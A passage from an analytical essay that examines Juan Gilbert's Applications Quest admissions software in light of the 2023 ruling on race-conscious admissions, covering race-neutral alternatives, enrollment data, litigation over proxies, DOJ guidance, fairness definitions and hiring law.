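The University of California has spent more than half a billion dollars on alternatives since its state's ban. At Berkeley, Black students were 6.32% of freshmen before the ban and 2.76% in 2019. Zachary Bleemer's 2023 study of the California system allows a rough comparison of methods:

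| Method | Estimated increase in underrepresented minority enrollment |
|---|---|
| Race-based affirmative action | 20% |
| Holistic review, at the six campuses that adopted it | about 7% |
| Guaranteed places for top students at each high school | less than 4% |

Holistic review is the closest of these to Gilbert's software, since both consider many attributes together. But an admissions reader can make allowances for an applicant from a poor school, while his formula only counts the applicant as different. A race-neutral version of Applications Quest might do better or worse than 7%.

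Making test scores optional seems to increase diversity a little. Christopher Bennett found that it raised underrepresented minority enrollment at private colleges by 10% to 12%, or about one percentage point of the entering class. In the simulation by Sirolly and colleagues, it reduced the loss of African American admissions at the most selective colleges only from 38% to 34%. Mark Long and Nicole Bateman studied 19 public universities in the nine states with bans and judged the race-neutral alternatives there "insufficient" to replace affirmative action.

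The national ruling of 2023 has had similar effects at selective colleges. The number of Black first-year students at the 85 most selective fell 19%, from 10,125 in the year before the decision to 8,183 in the year after, according to a Hechinger Report analysis that The Journalist's Resource cites. Political Wire's *Black Enrollment Is Down at Selective Colleges* (2026) quotes an Associated Press review of 20 selective colleges, which found that Black students' share of new students was smaller than in 2023 at almost all of them.

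The figures for fall 2026 are more mixed. At Harvard, the Black share of the entering class has fallen three years in a row, from 18% to 14%, then 11.5%, and now 9.3%. *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year* (Muir, 2026) gives these figures and those for Yale and Princeton. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education (2026) gives the Duke figures in *Black First-Year Enrollment Is Down at Duke University*.

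| Black share of first-year students | Fall 2025 | Fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| Yale | 12% | 10% |
| Princeton | 5% | 8.4% |
| Duke | 7% | 5% |

*Black Freshman Enrollment Falls at Harvard and Yale* (Cane, 2026) reports that Columbia's share also rose. *Black and Hispanic enrollment continues to fall at Johns Hopkins University* (Wolfe, 2026) reports another decline there. Princeton's share rebounded by more than three points in a year with no change in the law, which is a reason not to read too much into one campus or one class.

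These are counts of enrolled students, which depend on more than the end of racial preference. Harvard brought back its testing requirement for the class that entered in 2025, and applications fell by 11% that year, then rose by 15% the next. Harvard also now excludes students who do not report a race from its percentages, which makes its trend hard to interpret. Since none of these universities is known to have used Applications Quest, their figures cannot show how it would have performed. A university could test this fairly easily by running the program twice on a past year's qualified applicants, once with race and once without, and counting who was recommended each time. Gilbert does not appear to have published such a test.

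## Whether the method is lawful and fair after the 2023 ruling

The 2023 ruling almost certainly bars a university from running Applications Quest with race as an input. Leaving race out removes that problem but raises the question of how courts should treat race-neutral methods that officials adopt to change the racial makeup of a class. The Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to hear a case on part of that question.

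### The Court's reasoning, applied to Gilbert's program

Chief Justice John Roberts applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law. Under this test, a university that classifies people by race must show that the classification is necessary to achieve a compelling interest. Harvard is private, but the same standard applied to it under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by recipients of federal money. In the opinion, which Gillman and colleagues reprint in abridged form, Roberts found several faults in the two programs, and most of them apply to the 2006 design of Applications Quest.

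Roberts thought the universities' goals were too vague for a court to review. He called Harvard's goals of training future leaders and producing new knowledge commendable, but asked how a judge could measure them or know when a university had achieved them. The Difference Index that Gilbert's program produces doesn't answer this objection. It measures how different the applications are, not whether anyone learns more as a result, and Gilbert doesn't say what level would make a class diverse enough.

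Roberts also held that a university may never use race against an applicant. An appeals court had found that Harvard's consideration of race reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%. "College admissions are zero-sum," he wrote, so an advantage for some applicants disadvantages the rest. Harpalani argues that this holding quietly replaced the rule in *Grutter*, which forbade only an "undue burden" on other applicants, with one that forbids any burden. If he is right, treating race as only one of twenty attributes doesn't help Gilbert's case.

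The objection about stereotyping fits the program especially well. Roberts accused the universities of finding a benefit in "race for race's sake." Gilbert's formula adds 1 to the difference between two applicants when their racial categories differ, regardless of what either has experienced.

The program has something like an end point, which Roberts said the Harvard and North Carolina programs lacked. The advantage an applicant gets from race shrinks as that applicant's group grows, and disappears when the pool is divided evenly between groups. But Roberts rejected a similar idea when the universities promised to stop considering race once the numbers looked right. He replied that this would make race relevant forever.

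He made one allowance, letting universities consider what an applicant writes about how race affected his or her life, provided that any benefit is tied to something individual, such as the courage the applicant showed in overcoming discrimination. Applications Quest is badly suited to using this allowance. A reader can give such an essay a 10, but the formula only measures how far that 10 is from other applicants' scores, and a 1 may be just as far away. The program itself would therefore not reward the essay, though staff could do so when they screen applicants or review the recommendations.

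Gilbert's best reply is that his program favors no group in advance. If every applicant from group A were relabeled B and every applicant from group B were relabeled A, the program would recommend exactly the same people, because it records only whether two labels match. Michigan's old point system would fail this test, since the 20 points would move to different applicants. This symmetry is the most precise sense in which Gilbert's program gives no racial preference.

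But a quota that admitted equal numbers from every racial group would pass the test too, and the Court has rejected quotas since *Bakke*. Treating the groups symmetrically is therefore not enough. The ruling protects individuals, and in the earlier example with six applicants, P lost a place to R solely because of R's race. A university could answer the objection by showing that race never changed a recommendation, but then it would have no reason to enter race into the software.

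Gilbert and Roberts both start from the shortage of places. Gilbert concludes that since some qualified applicants must be rejected anyway, a university should choose among the qualified by a consistent rule that considers everything, including race. Roberts concludes from the same shortage that race can't be considered, because giving one applicant an advantage always disadvantages another. Gilbert may well be right about why people sue, but Roberts's argument concerns what they have to prove in court.

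### Leaving race out

A race-neutral method can still be unlawful if officials adopted it to discriminate. Under *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), courts look for that purpose by examining the policy's background, the events that led to it, what officials said, and whether it "bears more heavily on one race than another." A university that ran Applications Quest without race would have to explain why it chose the attributes it did.

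The leading case on admissions concerns Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in Virginia. In 2020 its school board dropped standardized tests, divided about 450 of the 550 seats among the area's middle schools, and began to consider factors such as family income and whether an applicant was still learning English. Asian American students had usually received 65% to 75% of offers. Under the new policy they received 54.36%, while the shares of white, Hispanic and Black students rose.

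A group of parents, the Coalition for TJ, sued. The trial judge ruled for the parents, finding that board members had set out to change the school's racial makeup. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, reversed by two votes to one. It reasoned that the policy had not harmed Asian Americans as a group, because their share of offers was still higher than their share of applicants. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in February 2024. In his dissent in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, which Justice Clarence Thomas joined, Alito (2024) objected that the Fourth Circuit had in effect allowed intentional discrimination "so long as it is not too severe."

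Alito's argument about measurement is the stronger one. If officials deliberately cut a group's chances, it shouldn't matter that the group is still doing well. But this doesn't settle whether the board's purpose was discriminatory. Wanting more Black and Hispanic students is different from wanting fewer Asian American students, although with a fixed number of seats, admitting more of some groups tends to mean admitting fewer of others.

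The Fourth Circuit's rule would probably protect Gilbert's program less than it protected the school. The largest group is the most likely to lose places under Applications Quest, and its share of places could easily fall below its share of applicants. In the earlier pool of 100, the 90 applicants from group A could receive eight of the ten places, or 80% of the places for 90% of the pool. The same could happen without a race column if another attribute correlated closely enough with race.

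Appeals courts now disagree about the rule. Roper, Kieser and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, a brief for parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, describe the split:

| Federal appeals court | Case from | Must challengers show that their group fell below a benchmark, such as its share of applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| First Circuit (2023) | Boston | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit (2023) | Fairfax County, Virginia | Yes |
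| Second Circuit (2024) | New York City | No |
| Third Circuit (2026) | Philadelphia | No |

In the New York case, the number of Asian American students admitted rose in some years under the disputed plan. The Second Circuit still let the lawsuit continue, because a policy meant to exclude people by race is unlawful even if it works badly. Of the three publicly named users of Applications Quest, only Clemson is in any of these four circuits.

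The Montgomery County case concerns a lottery for places at four selective middle schools. Students qualify by scoring in the 85th percentile or higher among students at schools with similar poverty levels. According to the parents' brief, a student from the wealthiest group of schools needed a math score in the 93rd percentile districtwide to enter the science lottery, while a student from the poorest group needed only the 60th. The district calls this a "colorblind lottery."

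On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, with arguments to follow in the coming months, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). The fairly narrow question is whether proving intentional discrimination requires challengers to show that a neutral policy disproportionately harmed their group. The Court could answer it without deciding whether seeking racial diversity by neutral means is itself a discriminatory purpose, a question that matters more for Gilbert's software. If the parents win, though, courts will spend more time on officials' motives, and a university's records of how it set up the program will matter more.

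None of these cases concerned software, and no court appears to have ruled on Applications Quest or any similar program for choosing a varied class.

### The federal government's position on proxies

The Trump administration has taken a harder line than the courts. In July 2025 the Justice Department (2025) issued guidance to organizations that receive federal money, including what it called "non-binding best practices." Under the guidance, as quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, race-neutral criteria are unlawful if organizations adopt them "with the intent to advantage or disadvantage individuals based on protected characteristics." Another firm, Hogan Lovells, quotes the department's advice to "rigorously evaluate and document" whether neutral criteria are proxies for race or sex. For example, under the guidance a program for low-income students must not target particular areas to achieve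 a racial result.

The Justice Department's guidance discourages some of the attributes that a race-neutral version of Applications Quest would most naturally use. Harvard EELP's *DOJ Issued New Guidance on Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) lists socioeconomic status, first-generation status and "lived experience" among the neutral hiring criteria that the guidance warns against, and describes the guidance as a reinterpretation of laws that had previously allowed such practices. The guidance is also in tension with *Fisher*, because the 2013 ruling required universities to look for race-neutral routes to diversity, which is roughly what the department now treats as suspicious.

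The department's advice is also hard to follow without legal risk. An admissions office must compare home region with race to learn whether they are correlated, and a record of that comparison could later help a plaintiff show intent.

The guidance does not bind courts, but universities that depend on federal grants may follow it anyway. The department was still pursuing admissions cases in July 2026, when it reached a settlement with the school board of Jersey City, New Jersey (Singh, 2026, *US DOJ says Jersey City college prep school to end DEI admissions*). The department described that case as one of race and national origin discrimination, so the case is little evidence of how it would treat a disputed proxy.

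A university using the race-neutral version would be safest if it chose its attributes for educational reasons and ran the program once. If an admissions office kept regrouping applicants, its saved runs would be strong evidence that it was secretly using race. Harpalani notes that plaintiffs who accuse a university of this have the burden of proof, and he expects some universities to rely less on numerical ratings because plaintiffs have used them as evidence. Gilbert, by contrast, advises universities to put more of the process in numbers.

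### Different meanings of fairness

Researchers who study automated decisions use several definitions of fairness, and three of them are especially relevant here:

- **Blindness.** The program does not receive the protected attribute, in this case race.
- **Equal treatment when race changes.** Changing one applicant's race, and nothing else in the file, never changes the result.
- **Balanced outcomes.** The program selects applicants from each racial group at about the same rate.

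A program that isn't given applicants' race will always treat an applicant the same way if only their race changes. Gilbert's defense relies on a weaker test, which swaps all the racial labels at once.

| Test | Race entered | Race left out |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Fails | Passes |
| One applicant's race changes | Can fail | Passes |
| All racial labels change places | Passes | Passes |
| Balanced outcomes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

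The race-neutral version would pass the first two tests even if another attribute stood in for race, as first-generation status could in the example with six applicants. Some researchers therefore ask whether the result would have been different if the applicant had grown up as a member of another race, including any resulting differences in schools, income and neighborhood. Neither version can guarantee that the result would have been the same, and nobody can determine this from an application file alone.

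Whether outcomes are balanced depends on the comparison. Removing race from the model that Lee and colleagues studied sharply reduced the share of underrepresented minorities among its top-ranked applicants. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a later paper on the same university, describes this as a loss of diversity without a meaningful academic gain. But selection rates were much closer to equal without race. The model put about 25% of underrepresented minority applicants in the top group, compared with 19% of everyone else. With race, the figures were about 66% and 11%. The model without race looks unfair only when compared with something outside the applicant pool, such as the state's population or the previous year's class.

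The third definition also conflicts with the law. A university could adjust the settings of Applications Quest until every group had the same selection rate, but that would be racial balancing, which Roberts called "patently unconstitutional."

### Choosing a group or scoring individuals

Most admissions and hiring software scores applicants one at a time, while Gilbert's program, Applications Quest, chooses a group. Places are limited in both cases, so one person's result depends on who else applied, as Dong, Garg and Dean point out in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*. Other applicants affect only the cutoff in a scoring model, but in Applications Quest they also affect how each applicant is assessed, because the program compares applicants by how different they are from each other.

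Applications Quest's decisions are harder to justify to rejected applicants than a scoring model's. A university using a scoring model can in principle tell applicants that higher grades would have helped. One using Applications Quest might have to tell them that they resembled too many other people, which they could neither have known nor changed. The program also departs from the common idea that similar people should receive similar treatment, since someone in a crowded cluster has a worse chance than someone in a small one. But a university is trying to assemble a class, and Gilbert is right that variety is a property of a group, so individual scores cannot show whether the top 20 people are all alike.

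Gilbert leaves the essays to human readers. Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) tried to automate that reading in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*. Research assistants and admissions officers rated 3,131 short essays for seven qualities, including leadership and a desire to help others. The researchers then trained language models on those ratings and used the models to rate essays from 309,594 applicants. The models reproduced the human ratings well across demographic groups.

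The essays were only about 150 words long, but students whose essays showed leadership were slightly more likely to graduate within six years, even after the researchers accounted for test scores and demographics, according to CU Boulder's *Should AI read your college essay?*. Sidney D'Mello, one of the researchers, said such tools should never replace admissions officers. No college was using the team's tools at the time.

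These models could repair a weakness in Gilbert's case for reproducibility, since a fixed model would give an essay the same score whichever team used it. But matching human ratings is a limited kind of fairness, because a model that accurately copies those ratings will also copy any bias the raters share.

An essay can also reveal a great deal about its writer's background. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, a 2021 study of 60,000 applications, also found a link to SAT scores. Deleting the race and income columns does not hide that information from a university's readers, and would not hide it from a model that replaced them. The law does not require complete blindness to race, since the 2023 ruling lets applicants write about it.

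### Hiring

Gilbert proposes the same method for employers. On ACM ByteCast, he gives the example of an employer who has about fifty qualified applicants but can interview only five. The program would recommend five who were holistically diverse. In the 2006 design, staff could do this by asking for five clusters and one person from each.

The law on using race in hiring was strict well before 2023. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, and since 1991 a worker has been able to prove a violation by showing that race was "a motivating factor," even if other factors contributed. Gilbert comes close to admitting that race is such a factor when he defends his method by saying race is just one criterion among many. The Supreme Court has let employers consider race under some voluntary plans to correct a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated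 jobs, but it never accepted diversity for its own sake as a reason to consider race in hiring, as it did for university admissions in *Grutter*.

Using race to draw up an interview list is therefore risky even if the employer ignores race in the final choice, because the 45 or so people who get no interview lose their chance at the job. According to Pillsbury, the Justice Department's 2025 guidance also treats "diverse slate" requirements, which call for a varied set of finalists, as presumptively unlawful.

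An employer that leaves race out of its decisions can still violate Title VII, which also bars neutral practices that disproportionately exclude a racial group without a good business reason. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, but rejected applicants can still sue. Under the four-fifths rule, regulators have traditionally treated it as a warning sign when a practice selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group.

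The rule works poorly for a list of five. Suppose 40 of the 50 qualified applicants belong to group A and 10 to group B. Four interviews for A and one for B give both groups an interview rate of 10%. Any other split fails the rule, including three and two, which gives A a rate of 7.5% and B a rate of 20%. Nobody could infer much from a single list, but a company that used the program for hundreds of openings might consistently select one group at a lower rate, quite possibly the larger one.

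Current hiring tools have the more familiar problem of racial disparities in whom they recommend. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, published in May 2026, describes a study of 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 150 employers, all screened by one company's software. In the study, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the software's recommendations failed the four-fifths rule for their group. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most favored group, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

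The bias disappeared when the researchers combined all the positions, because high rates for some jobs canceled out low rates for others. Anyone testing Applications Quest should therefore check each applicant pool separately. An average across thirty universities or several hundred job openings could look balanced even if the program regularly disadvantaged one group in some pools and another group in others.

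The study also found that the software rejected some people everywhere they applied. Applications Quest might do this less, since someone who is typical of one pool may be unusual in another. But it chooses only among people already judged qualified. If an employer used a biased tool to make that judgment, Applications Quest could not select the applicants that tool had wrongly rejected.
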